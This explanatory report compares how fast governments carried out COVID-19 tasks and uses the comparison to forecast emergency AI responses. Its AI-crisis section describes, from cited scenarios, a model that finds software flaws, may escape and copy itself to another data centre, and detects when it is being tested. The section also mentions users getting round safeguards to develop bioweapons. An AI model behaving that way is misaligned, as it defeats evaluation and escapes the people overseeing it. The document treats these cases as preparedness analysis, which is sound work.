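# What COVID-19 response speeds predict about how institutions would react to an AI crisis

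## What is being compared, and how is the speed of a response measured?

In March 2020 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, reopened two emergency lending schemes from the 2008 financial crisis within five days of announcing them. Its new scheme for small and mid-sized firms, the Main Street Lending Program, took 88 days to open, according to dates the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published in 2021.

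During the COVID-19 pandemic, the same governments did some things in days and took many months to do others. One possible explanation is that officials could act almost at once when the legal power, money and procedures already existed, but had to wait when something needed to be built first.

If that explanation holds, it can also be applied outside public health, to tasks that nobody has yet attempted. The obvious candidates are three emergency actions on artificial intelligence, namely stopping people from using a deployed AI system (a halt), testing a suspect system quickly, and cutting off the computing power that such systems need. Comparing what each action requires with what already exists would give a rough forecast, before an emergency, of how quickly it would happen. Earlier work on AI emergencies, including *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), has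 also borrowed from pandemic planning, but a comparison of speeds is narrower.

### Why the unit is the task

A task is a concrete piece of work whose start and end an outsider can date, such as opening a loan scheme, approving a laboratory test or taking a model offline. "Responding to COVID-19" is too broad to be a task, because nobody can name the day a government finished doing it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same unit. It describes each thing a government might have to do in an AI crisis as a function applied to a target, such as "contain" applied to "deployment", and counts 65 critical pairs.

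Rating a whole government or agency as fast or slow would hide the variation that needs explaining. The Federal Reserve, for example, would rate as middling, which describes neither of its two performances. Speed also varied within Thailand's health system. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* compares 1,435 events from January 2024 to June 2025 with a target of 7 days to detect an outbreak, 1 day to report it and 7 days to respond. Half of the events met all three parts. For dangerous communicable diseases, the authorities responded on time in 99% of events but detected only 71% on time. None of the events in hotels, which made up about 3% of the total, met the full target.

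Comparing tasks within one institution also holds constant many other factors that could affect speed, such as the country's wealth, its politics and the quality of its leaders. If a rich country closes its borders sooner than a poor one, any of these could be the reason. But if one central bank opens one scheme in three days and another in 88, in the same spring and under the same chair, most of them can be ruled out. Complexity remains a possible explanation because new schemes are often more complicated too, so the comparison narrows the explanations without settling on one.

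### Two clocks

Decision time runs from the first credible warning to the formal decision to act. Delivery time runs from that decision to the first real effect, such as a loan made or a model taken offline. The distinction matters because the two kinds of delay have different remedies. For example, extra laboratories don't help a cabinet decide sooner.

An invented case shows how much the measured response time depends on the choice of end point. On 2 March, a health ministry's chief scientist warns the minister in writing that infected people will keep going to work because they cannot afford to stay home. The minister signs and announces a sick-pay grant on 12 March. The first workers apply through the website on 2 April, and the first payment reaches a worker on 27 April.

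| Date | Event | Days since the warning | Days since the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Written warning | 0 | – |
| 12 March | Minister signs and announces the grant | 10 | 0 |
| 2 April | Applications open | 31 | 21 |
| 27 April | First payment | 56 | 46 |

The ministry's press office can truthfully report a response time of 10 days. An auditor who counts until the scheme opened will record 31 days, and the worker waited 56. Decision time was 10 days and delivery time was 46. Suppose that the same minister, also on 12 March, ordered schools to close under a public health act already in force, and that they shut on 16 March. Delivery time for that order was four days, compared with 46 for the scheme.

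Real responses are harder to date. Main Street opened on 6 July 2020 and had bought only one loan, of $12 million, by 15 July, according to the Congressional Oversight Commission (2020), a panel Congress created to oversee the spending. The Commission said the opening took more than three months, while the New York Fed's dates give 88 days. The longer figure is possible only if the count starts from some earlier statement of intent. The Commission also noted that just announcing the emergency schemes had improved the markets in which large companies borrow, so a scheme can have an effect before it lends anything. The most workable rule is probably to count delivery as the first time a measure does what its makers set it up to do, and to record any effect of the announcement separately. Under that rule, if a government has announced a halt but customers are still using the model, the halt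 has a decision time but no delivery time yet.

The start of the decision time is less certain, because someone has to judge which warning was the first credible one, and hindsight makes early warnings look more credible than they did at the time. Two careful people could date the first credible warning of the same disaster weeks apart. Decision times therefore need wider margins of error than delivery times, for which the start and end are usually both documented.

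Neither clock includes the time before anyone notices the danger, which outbreak specialists measure separately. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* reviewed public health events in five countries and found median times of 6 days for detection, 0 for reporting and 8 for the early response. Only a minority of events met all three targets. An AI danger could go unnoticed for a long time, and even after someone notices it, the warning may not reach anyone in government. In one scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, worried employees of an AI company see the danger coming but do not know whom to tell.

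### What a task needs

Six inputs cover most of what a task can lack. Legal authority is the right to order or permit an action, and an existing power is authority that an official can already use without new legislation. Money means funds that somebody may lawfully spend on the task, which even a rich government may not have available. Staff are people able and free to do the work. Data are the facts the work depends on, such as who is infected or which customers are running a given AI model. Technique is knowing how to do the work, such as having a test that works or a procedure that people have used before. Federal Reserve officials said the 2008 schemes returned quickly because staff already knew them, according to the congressional auditors' report, GAO's *Federal Reserve Lending Programs* (2020). The last input is an organization to carry out the task, such as a payments agency, a network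 of laboratories or a private company.

New capacity is the staff, equipment, software or procedures that people must put in place before a task can go ahead. If several of these are missing and people can work on them at the same time, delivery takes at least as long as the slowest one. The waits add up when one has to be in place before work on another can start.

In the invented sick-pay grant, the ministry had the authority and the money on 12 March. It lacked a website, which took 21 days to build, and a way of checking claims against payroll records, which took 46. Both teams started on the day of the decision, so the first payment came on day 46, and doubling the website team would not have made it any earlier. If the payroll team had needed the finished website before starting, the first payment would have come on day 67. The first thing to look for when forecasting a speed is therefore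 the slowest missing input, meaning whichever of the six takes longest to obtain.

Mengesha and colleagues ask a yes-or-no version of the same question. For each scenario, they judge whether a competent government could field a given capability in time without specific preparation. They found that all but one of the thirteen capabilities they rated needed such preparation. Scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system depended on up to twelve of the thirteen at once, with no realistic substitute for any of them, so the response would fail if even one were missing. That fits the idea of a slowest missing input well, but the evidence is thin. The team did its own rating, covered 13 of its 65 capabilities, scored each at most twice and calls the numbers illustrative. The ratings also assume a generic competent government. The team leaves what a particular state actually has, which it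 calls capacity, for later work.

### AI models and who can switch them off

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs, such as an answer or working code. Most current models learn to do this from data. This learning produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

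A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, so the label shifts to newer systems over time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define the term loosely as "particularly capable" general-purpose AI. Officials who want to act on such models need a more precise definition. Under the US executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models" with the help of classified tests of their hacking ability.

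Deployment means making a model available for use, either to customers or only inside the company that built it. Outsiders may not know about a purely internal deployment. An evaluation is a systematic test, before or after deployment, of what a model can do and how it might cause harm. An emergency evaluation is an urgent test of a model or an incident already under suspicion. Compute usually means the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run models.

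For most purposes, the developer has the most direct control over a model. A company that keeps its model's weights private can train the model further, screen inputs and outputs with automatic classifiers, and enforce rules of use, the three methods that *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists for closed models. It can also withdraw the model. Cloud companies have the next most direct control, because they rent out the machines on which many models run and can cut off a customer even when the developer is unwilling or unable to act.

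Governments generally cannot switch off an AI system themselves. They rely on a developer or cloud company to carry out their legal orders, so much depends on which orders existing powers allow. The American order of June 2026 adds little to those powers. It sets up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and its section on frontier models does not authorize compulsory licensing.

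Once the developer of an open-weight model has published its weights for anyone to download, nobody can switch the model off everywhere. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the risks then spread irreversibly across borders, and users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. An order to halt such a model therefore lacks one of the six inputs, a body able to carry it out, and this will not change with time.

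### What counts as an AI crisis

An AI crisis is an event in which an AI system threatens to cause severe harm before ordinary law-making and regulation could finish. Two quite different kinds of event fit this definition.

In the first scenario, described by Wasil and colleagues, users get around the safeguards of a publicly released model and use it to develop biological weapons. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can close accounts, repair the safeguard or take the model down. If it is an open-weight model, the developer can do none of these things, and the response has to rely on whatever general protections the public has against biological attack.

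The second kind is loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its operators cannot direct or stop. In the scenario from Wasil and colleagues, a company under pressure from competitors uses a new model for its own AI research. The model becomes good at finding flaws in software, and the safety staff start to fear that it will break out of its secure environment and copy itself to a distant data centre. Evaluations no longer reassure them much, because the model can tell when it is being tested. Mengesha and colleagues imagine the next stage, with the model already running on rented cloud machines, and ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers would apply to the company renting out the machines.

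Some losses of control over AI are too minor to be crises. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such events from public information, points out that a chatbot slipping past one of its restrictions technically counts as loss of control. The study describes a three-band scale from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. "Deviation" covers harm too small to have national consequences. "Bounded" loss of control causes severe damage that is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. The speed of an emergency response should matter most in the bounded band, because ordinary repairs can deal with most deviations and only earlier precautions could have helped once a loss of control is strict.

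Misuse and loss of control probably also differ in how much existing institutions can help. In the ratings by Mengesha and colleagues, states could rely partly on institutions they already have in scenarios involving biological weapons and cyberattacks, but mostly could not in loss-of-control scenarios. If speed depends on what is already in place, governments would respond more slowly to loss of control than to misuse, though that ranking rests on the same small set of judgements.

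## Which pandemic tasks took days and which took months?

The table sorts eight tasks from the United States and Britain by delivery time. All the dates fall in 2020.

| Task | Decision | First effect | Days | Ready | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay-at-home order, California | 19 March | 19 March: order in force | 0 | Authority | Nothing essential |
| Ban on travellers from China, US | 31 January | 2 February: ban in force | 2 | Authority, border staff, airline checks | Capacity to screen exempt travellers |
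| Stay-at-home order, England | 23 March | 26 March: regulations in force | 3 | Authority, police | Text of the regulations |
| Relief payments, US | 27 March | 10 April: first deposits | 14 | Money, tax records, payment system | New software, data on people who file no tax return |
| National contact tracing, England | 23 April | 28 May: service opens | 35 | Money, a small expert team | Thousands of staff, fast test results |
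| Tracing app, England and Wales | 12 April | 24 September: national launch | 165 | Money, developers | A technique that worked on iPhones |
| National hospital data, US | 29 March | November: over 80% of hospitals reporting | About 220 | An older reporting network | Common definitions, a duty to report |
| First COVID-19 vaccine | 10 January | 8 December: first dose outside a trial | 333 | Vaccine designs from earlier research | Trial results, factories |

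Some of these dates are judgement calls. No single decision started vaccine development, so that row begins on the day Chinese scientists' genome sequence of the virus became public. The US government opened its hospital data platform after 12 days and a pilot of the British app began after 22 days, so both tasks would look fairly fast if the table used those end points. It uses later dates because the makers of both tools wanted national coverage, which a stay-at-home order achieves on its first day. The eight tasks are well-documented examples, not a random sample.

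A long delivery time does not prove bad management, because some delays came from waiting for things that nobody could have obtained much sooner. Most of the slow tasks involved both this kind of waiting and avoidable mistakes.

### What the Oxford tracker records

The Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker is the best-known dataset on government responses, but it could not have supplied most of this table. Researchers at the University of Oxford started it in March 2020, and volunteers coded the policies of more than 180 countries day by day until the end of 2022. Each policy has a scale. For stay-at-home rules, 0 means no measure, 1 means a recommendation, 2 means a requirement with exceptions such as exercise and food shopping, and 3 means a requirement with almost no exceptions.

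Hale, Angrist and colleagues (2021), in *A global panel database of pandemic policies*, convert each level above zero into a score out of 100:

score = 100 × (v − 0.5 × (F − f)) / N

Here v is the policy's level on a given day and N is the highest possible level. F is 1 if the coders record how much of the country the policy covers, and f is 1 if it covers the whole country and 0 if it covers only part. A nationwide stay-at-home order at level 2 scores 100 × 2/3, or about 67. The same order in a single region scores 100 × 1.5/3, or 50. The tracker's main figure, the Stringency Index, is the average of nine such scores. Eight concern closures and limits on movement or gatherings, and the ninth public information campaigns.

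That selection favours tasks that a government can carry out by issuing an order. The index excludes vaccines, hospital data and tracing apps. The wider database does include contact tracing, but it scores the policy, from 0 for none to 2 for tracing all cases, and not the results. The score need not change if tracers reach 90% of contacts one month and 60% the next. The tracker also omits the date of the decision behind each policy, so it can't be used to calculate delivery times. It works well for comparing when countries imposed the same restriction, but official texts and auditors' reports are better evidence for everything else in the table.

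### Entry bans and stay-at-home orders

*Proclamation 9984* (Trump, 2020) barred entry to the United States for most foreign nationals who had been in mainland China during the previous 14 days. President Trump issued it on 31 January 2020, the day after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, and it took effect on 2 February. The Immigration and Nationality Act already allowed a president to suspend the entry of foreigners, so Congress did not have to act. Airlines and border officers already checked every passenger's papers, and the proclamation added one more ground for turning someone away.

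The ban was partly a substitute for screening everyone who arrived from China, because building enough capacity to do that would have taken much longer than two days. More than 14,000 people a day had travelled from China to the United States in the 2019 fiscal year, and Trump wrote that the government could not effectively evaluate and monitor everyone who was still arriving. But US citizens, permanent residents and many of their relatives could still enter, and the *New York Times* later counted nearly 40,000 arrivals on direct flights from China in the two months after the ban. Those travellers still needed screening, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, was then carrying out at five airports. The virus had also already passed between two people inside the country. The two-day figure therefore shows how quickly the ban took effect,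 but it can't be used to estimate how many infections the ban prevented.

Governors could issue stay-at-home orders quickly because existing laws gave them the power. On 19 March 2020, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered residents to follow the state public health officer's instruction to stay at home, effective immediately. He cited the state's health code and a 1970 emergency services law. Other governors used similar powers under their own states' laws. Moreland and colleagues (2020), in a study for the CDC, counted 42 states and territories that issued mandatory stay-at-home orders between March and the end of May.

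In England, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told people to stay at home in a broadcast on the evening of 23 March. The regulations that made this enforceable came into force at 1 p.m. on 26 March. The health secretary made them under an emergency procedure in the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which did not require a prior vote in Parliament. Until then, the police had no general offence of leaving home to enforce. Many people stayed in anyway, so the announcement probably changed behaviour before the regulations took effect.

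These orders could start quickly partly because the public mostly carried them out. A government doesn't have to hire anybody before people can stay at home, although it needs staff and money to enforce the rule and support those who lose income. How long governments waited to issue the orders, and how some of the orders later fared in court, are separate questions.

### Relief payments

The US relief payments needed a new law because no existing power allowed the Treasury to send $1,200 to most adults. The president signed that law, the CARES Act, on 27 March 2020. The first payments reached bank accounts 14 days later, on 10 April, according to *A message from the Commissioner* (2020), sent to staff by the head of the IRS, the federal tax agency. In those two weeks, employees worked out what the law required, wrote and tested the software, calculated each payment and sent the instructions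 through the banking system. The first round came to almost $150 billion for more than 80 million households. In an audit, the Treasury's tax inspector, TIGTA, reported the same start date and counted more than 157 million payments by 21 May.

In 2008, the IRS took 75 days to send the first payments under a similar law, 61 days longer than in 2020. The Congressional Research Service (2020) notes that the agency drew on its 2008 experience when it ran the new programme. The two efforts are unusually easy to compare because one agency did almost the same job twice, but experience was not the only difference. Congress gave the IRS $500.7 million to run the 2020 payments, compared with $270 million in 2008. The 2008 payments also depended on tax returns for 2007, which many people were still filing that spring. In 2020 the IRS could use returns for 2018 or 2019, and it already had one of these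 for most of the people it had to pay, so some of the time it saved came from having the data on file.

The effect of the data is easier to see within the 2020 programme, where the law, the agency and the budget were the same for everyone. In mid-April, more than 81 million payments went to people whose recent tax return the IRS had already processed and who had received their last refund by direct deposit, according to the Tax Policy Center's *The IRS Delivered Economic Impact Payments In Record Time*. People without such records waited longer. According to the Congressional Research Service, the IRS announced only on 18 May that it would soon start sending debit cards to 4 million people for whom it had no bank details. GAO, the congressional auditor, found that people who do not have to file tax returns were especially hard to pay.

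By mid-to-late May, about six in ten working-age adults at or below the poverty line reported having received a payment, compared with 78% of other potentially eligible adults. These are survey answers, and some poor households may have been confused about what had arrived, but the gap is large and consistent with missing records having delayed payments to poorer adults. The fast payments do not seem to have been made especially carelessly, since GAO put the rate of improper payments at around 2%.

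The 14-day figure therefore applies to the best-documented part of the population. The programme was fast or slow depending on whether the IRS already knew where to send the money.

### Contact tracing in England

Contact tracers find the people an infected person has recently met and ask them to isolate. England's public health agency ran a small tracing service at the start of 2020, but the government suspended comprehensive tracing in mid-March as infections rose. Laboratories were one of the problems. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) found that the country had a reliable test in January but no coordinated laboratory capacity, according to a summary in Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*. Widespread community testing had therefore stopped by March.

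The health secretary, Matt Hancock, announced a national tracing programme on 23 April. It opened on 28 May, 35 days later and more than ten weeks after the suspension.

The most obvious shortage was of staff, and the government filled it quickly. In May 2020 the health department signed contracts for 3,000 health professionals and 18,000 call handlers, according to *The government's approach to test and trace in England* (2020) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor. But the department had far too little work for them, and by 17 June the health professionals were busy for 4% of their time and the call handlers for 1%. It had had very little information about how many people it would need, and for the first three months it could not change the numbers under the call-handler contracts. From November 2020 to May 2021, daily utilisation rates were still between 11% and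 49%, against a target average of 50%, according to the National Audit Office's *Test and trace in England* (2021).

A lack of money did not hold the service back either. It had a budget of £22 billion for the 2020–21 financial year, and by the end of October it had spent £4 billion, about £2 billion less than forecast.

Slow test results were a more serious bottleneck. Tracers usually could not begin on a case until a laboratory had confirmed it, so hiring more tracers would not have shortened the wait. In June, 93% of people who took a test in person in the community got their result within 24 hours, but by mid-October only 14% did. Schools and universities had reopened in September, and the service had not planned for such a sharp rise in demand.

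In its first week, the service reached about 5,900 infected people and more than 50,000 of their contacts. By early November it had reached 1.4 million contacts. That was 66% of the close contacts it knew about, below the 80% minimum that the government's scientific advisers had set for an effective system. The weekly share fell from 91% at the end of May to 60% at the end of October, partly because early cases more often came from outbreaks in places like care homes, where one call to a manager can reach dozens of contacts.

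Five weeks is not long to recruit 21,000 people and connect them to a new national system. A stronger criticism than slowness is that the government may not have needed to start from so little. Local authorities employed public health directors with a legal duty to control outbreaks, but the National Audit Office found no evidence that the department had considered using local authorities' staff for the calls. An internal government review of 15 other countries found that none had expanded tracing by outsourcing it to private companies, and that they had generally built on their existing tracing and public health expertise. By the end of October, 60 English local authorities had set up their own schemes, mainly to find people the national service could not reach.

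The service's managers told the auditors that building up central capacity first was the only feasible approach in the time available. They may have been right about May, when local teams were small and busy. Their argument is weaker for the months that followed, when thousands of call handlers had almost nothing to do and some local authorities lacked the money to expand. Even good tracing could have had only a limited effect, because many of the people tracers contacted could not afford to isolate. The inquiry listed insufficient financial and practical support among the obstacles to compliance.

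### National hospital data

On 29 March 2020, Vice President Mike Pence asked US hospitals to report their patients and spare beds through a network that the CDC had long used to track infections caught in hospital. Twelve days later the health department, HHS, launched a new platform called HHS Protect and gave hospitals five ways to send data. Both dates come from GAO's *HHS's Collection of Hospital Capacity Data* (2021). One of the five ways was through TeleTracking, a private company that had won a $10 million contract on 6 April, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2020). Its reporting system opened four days after the contract award, so the software was among the tasks that took days.

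Agreeing on what to count took longer. When HHS Protect opened, it had no data dictionary, the document that defines each item in a dataset. Officials in one state said that 80% of the reporting questions they received from hospitals were about definitions, such as what counted as an intensive care bed. Hospitals in another state did not know whether to include nursery beds. Two hospitals with identical wards could therefore have reported different numbers without federal officials knowing. In January 2021, HHS was still holding webinars to explain the definition of an intensive care bed. By June 2021, hospitals also faced 116 questions, with more than 52 items to report every day.

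HHS also lacked an effective way to make hospitals report. On 2 September 2020, the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, made reporting a condition of payment. HHS officials said participation rose after that, and by November more than 80% of hospitals were reporting. Coverage may have passed 80% a little earlier, so the 220-day figure is approximate. Before then, HHS had used the incomplete data to decide how much of the antiviral drug remdesivir each state should get.

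Some of the delay was avoidable. In July, HHS told hospitals to stop sending these data through the CDC's network, giving them only days to change their procedures. Hospital staff who spoke to NPR, the US public radio network, described no problems with the older system and said hospitals had used it for 15 years. HHS officials told GAO they made the switch because the CDC's data were incomplete and the CDC could not add questions about remdesivir quickly enough. The White House had wanted the new questions within four days, but the CDC said it needed longer to comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act, which usually requires agencies to seek public comment before they collect information from more than ten people.

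The longest delay came before the pandemic. In 2006 Congress ordered HHS to build a nationwide network for sharing public health data in an emergency. GAO reported in 2017 that the department had made little progress, and HHS still had no working system when the pandemic began, about 13 years after the order.

Some states were better prepared. One had an automated feed that updated its hospital bed figures every ten minutes, and another adapted a system it had used during natural disasters. All three states that GAO interviewed relied on their own data. Officials in one of these states said that hospitals had already resolved their shortages by the time HHS called about them.

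### Tracing apps

A tracing app uses Bluetooth to record which other phones have been nearby, and warns their owners if the user reports an infection. Hancock announced a British app on 12 April 2020, and a first version went live on the Isle of Wight on 4 May. NHS Test and Trace's *NHS COVID-19 app* (2021) reports more than 56,000 downloads there, equivalent to about 40% of the island's population. 82% of survey respondents found the app very easy to download. The evaluation did not measure whether it reduced infections.

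Other governments had been just as quick. According to the same evaluation, Austria launched its tracing app on 25 March, India on 2 April, Norway on 16 April and Australia on 26 April. Writing and releasing an app evidently takes weeks, and on that measure tracing apps were among the fast tasks.

Making a contact-tracing app that worked was harder. Apple restricted what an app could do over Bluetooth while a phone was locked or its owner was using another app. When the British government abandoned its first version on 18 June, it said that the app had recognised 75% of nearby Android phones but only 4% of iPhones. Apple and Google controlled the technique it needed. They had released a joint tool on 20 May that solved much of the problem, but it was incompatible with the British design. The tool kept the record of contacts on each person's phone, while the British app sent it to a central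 database, which health officials wanted to use to study the epidemic.

Germany had also planned a central database but dropped that plan on 26 April, before the joint tool was ready. It launched its app 51 days later, on 16 June. Britain switched about eight weeks after Germany and took another 98 days to launch its app in England and Wales, on 24 September. If Britain had matched Germany's dates, people in England could have had a working app more than three months earlier. Some of that difference may reflect careful testing, but most of it looks avoidable.

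Some other countries launched apps early but got little benefit from them. Norway suspended its app in June 2020 after its data protection authority objected to how much information the app collected. When the Australian government closed its app in 2022, it said the app had found only 17 close contacts whom human tracers had missed. A tracing app's launch date is therefore a poor guide to when, or whether, the public benefited.

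### Vaccines

The vaccine took the longest to deliver of anything in the table, but it is the clearest example of a slow task that people did quickly. The first COVID-19 vaccine took eleven months. The previous record was probably the mumps vaccine, which took about four years and reached the US market in 1967.

Moderna and US government scientists settled on the design of their vaccine on 13 January 2020, only three days after the virus's genome became public. They could move this fast because earlier work on MERS, a related coronavirus, had shown which protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. Moderna also had an existing method for making vaccines from messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions to cells. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, 63 days after the design was final. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech began human trials in April.

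Researchers spent most of the eleven months gathering evidence that a vaccine was safe and effective. Both teams started their final trials on 27 July. In such a trial, half of the volunteers get the vaccine and half get a placebo, and then researchers have to wait for enough of them to catch the disease in everyday life. Of the about 43,000 participants in the Pfizer trial, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group fell ill. Because the groups were about the same size, the vaccine's efficacy was roughly 1 − 8/162, or 95%.

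Larger trials, or trials in places with more infections, would have produced those cases sooner. The safety follow-up was harder to shorten. The US drug regulator wanted about two months of follow-up after the final dose for at least half of the participants, and the two Pfizer doses were three weeks apart, so even a trial that recruited everybody on its first day would have needed nearly twelve weeks. The Pfizer trial took about sixteen weeks to reach its final results. Better management could therefore have saved only about a month at this stage, unless regulators had accepted less evidence.

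Manufacturing could have added many more months. Companies normally wait for trial results before they pay for large-scale production, because most experimental vaccines fail. In 2020, governments took on much of that financial risk. The US programme, Operation Warp Speed, began on 15 May and paid manufacturers to make doses that might have had to be thrown away. This allowed production and trials to run at the same time. Production still limited the number of doses. Pfizer had hoped to make 100 million doses in 2020 but halved that target in November, partly because it had trouble obtaining raw materials.

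Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December and gave the first dose outside a trial six days later. The United States began vaccinating on 14 December, and officials aimed to reach 20 million people by the end of the month. By 30 December, according to the CDC, the federal government had distributed about 12.4 million doses and 2.8 million people had received one. The holidays and a lag in reporting explain some of the gap, but many states also said they had too little money and too few staff to give the injections, even though they had known for months that a vaccine was likely to arrive that winter.

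## Does reusing existing powers explain the difference?

Most of the fast tasks in 2020 used existing powers and systems, but they also tended to be simpler than the slow ones. Ordering people to stay at home is easier than vaccinating them, whatever the law allows. Comparing tasks that differed mainly in whether they used existing powers and systems helps to separate the two explanations.

### Old and new lending schemes at the Federal Reserve

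The Federal Reserve authorised 13 emergency lending schemes between March and September 2020. This table uses GAO's dates for when the Fed announced each scheme and when it could start making transactions. Five of the 13 were parts of the Main Street Lending Program, which the table groups into one row for businesses and one for non-profit organisations.

| Scheme | Used in 2008? | Announced | Opened | Days |
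|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary Dealer Credit Facility | Yes | 17 March | 20 March | 3 |
| Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility | Yes | 18 March | 23 March | 5 |
| Paycheck Protection Program Liquidity Facility | No | 9 April | 16 April | 7 |
| Commercial Paper Funding Facility | Yes | 17 March | 14 April | 28 |
| Municipal Liquidity Facility | No | 9 April | 26 May | 47 |
| Main Street, non-profits | No | 17 July | 4 September | 49 |
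| Secondary Market Corporate Credit Facility | No | 23 March | 12 May | 50 |
| Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility | Yes | 23 March | 17 June | 86 |
| Main Street, businesses | No | 9 April | 6 July | 88 |
| Primary Market Corporate Credit Facility | No | 23 March | 29 June | 98 |

The median delay was about 17 days for the four revived schemes and about 50 for the six new ones. *The Fed's Emergency Lending Evolves* (Sablik, 2020) dates Main Street's launch to June, when banks could register as lenders, but the scheme could not buy loans until 6 July.

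A difference in legal authority can't explain the gap, because all 13 schemes relied on the same clause. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the central bank lend beyond its usual borrowers in "unusual and exigent circumstances", if the Treasury secretary approves. A lack of money doesn't explain Main Street's delay either. Congress had made up to $454 billion available for such schemes 13 days before the Federal Reserve announced Main Street. By 10 June the Treasury had put $37.5 billion into the programme, according to the Congressional Oversight Commission (2020), but the programme still had not bought a loan.

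For the Main Street Lending Program, the Federal Reserve mainly lacked terms that banks and businesses would accept. The Primary Dealer Credit Facility lent to about two dozen banks and brokers that the New York Fed already traded with. Main Street needed hundreds of banks to lend to ordinary companies and then sell it 95% of each loan. The Federal Reserve asked for public comments in April and again in June. It cut the minimum size of some loans from $1 million to $500,000 and then to $250,000, and lengthened repayment from four years to five. Officials told GAO that these consultations were part of the reason the programme did not open until July.

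By 15 November 2020, Main Street had lent about $5 billion of a possible $600 billion, in 522 transactions. This low total is weaker evidence of slowness than the opening date, because the Federal Reserve had designed Main Street as a backstop, with interest rates above normal market rates, and officials expected few borrowers when private credit was available. But trade associations also blamed the complicated terms and the rule that banks keep 5% of each loan, which made some lenders doubt that the work was worthwhile.

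Two schemes were exceptions to the pattern of revived schemes opening faster than new ones. The Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility, which lent against bundles of consumer and business loans, was a revival but took 86 days to open. The Federal Reserve issued a version of its terms as late as 12 May, and on 10 June the Treasury had not yet invested any of the $10 billion it had promised to cover losses. Either could have delayed the opening. The Paycheck Protection Program Liquidity Facility was new but opened in a week. It lent to financial institutions against loans that the federal government had fully guaranteed, so the Federal Reserve faced no risk of loss and had little to work out. In both cases, the speed depended on how much work remained, and whether a scheme was new or revived was only a rough guide to that.

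### Coronavirus tests in South Korea and the United States

In 2015 an outbreak of MERS infected 186 people in South Korea. The country had no approved test for the disease, so hospitals had to use products sold only for research, and officials needed time to determine which were accurate and safe. The government then created an emergency approval procedure for tests. Lee (2020) reports in *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* that the government also set up a national system for accrediting laboratories and raised the budget for contagious diseases and quarantine from $58 million to $135 million in one year.

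South Korea found its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. On 28 January, the disease control agency invited manufacturers to apply for emergency approval, and the next day it published its own testing method for their reference. The regulator approved the first kit on 4 February. By 7 February, 47 medical institutions had passed training and proficiency checks and begun testing, which raised national capacity from 2,000 to 20,000 tests a day. These dates come from *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025).

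The United States had a similar emergency power, dating from 2004, and used it just as quickly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products, authorised the CDC's test on 4 February, one day after receiving the complete application and on the same day as the first South Korean approval. But within a week, public health laboratories reported that one component of the kit did not work properly. By 21 February only seven of these laboratories were using the test, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022). No other developer had an authorised test until 29 February.

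A second audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), examined how the CDC made the kits. The agency assigned the work to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and no written procedures for making test kits. The lab's lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. The CDC then sent out kits before it had finished its quality checks. Its own investigation, *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, found that one component was contaminated and another had a design flaw.

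The United States already had an agency, the CDC, that was usually the first to make a test for a new disease. Its influenza laboratory produced a test every year, but its coronavirus laboratory had never been set up for production. Supply grew quickly once the CDC's contractors took over manufacturing. They released more than 1 million tests in the first week of March, and the total had passed 10 million by the third week.

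European laboratories also received contaminated commercial materials, which delayed testing in several countries, according to *Delayed Laboratory Response to COVID-19 Caused by Molecular Diagnostic Contamination*. But 38 laboratories in 24 European countries could test for the virus by 29 January. The American failure did more damage because the public laboratories all depended on one kit. South Korea, by contrast, had invited about 20 companies to develop tests and had approved four by the end of February.

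Comparing South Korea's responses in 2016 and 2020 is more informative, because the country and the law were the same. The government first used its emergency approval procedure in 2016, for the Zika virus, and took about 60 days to get approved kits into private laboratories, compared with 10 days in 2020. Both tests used PCR, a method that copies genetic material until there is enough to detect, so the technical problem was similar. The main difference seems to be that in 2020 officials could reuse the detailed procedures from the first attempt. Park and colleagues warn that a completely unfamiliar pathogen, or a reliance on imported materials, would have slowed the response. They work for the agency whose success they describe, but the key dates are on the public record.

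### A supplement and a new benefit

The CARES Act of 27 March 2020 allows a rougher comparison. It added $600 a week to the unemployment benefits that US states already paid and created a separate benefit, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, for self-employed people and others the existing system excluded.

States could pay the supplement by adding a fixed sum to payments they were already making, and most were doing so before the end of April. Congress chose a flat amount partly because many states' old computer systems could not easily calculate a different sum for each worker. The new benefit required new application forms and a way to check earnings that no employer had reported, and many states did not start paying it until May. States' start dates varied too much to give a single figure for the delay, but the supplement generally came first, as expected if reusing existing systems is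 faster.

### New tasks that started within days

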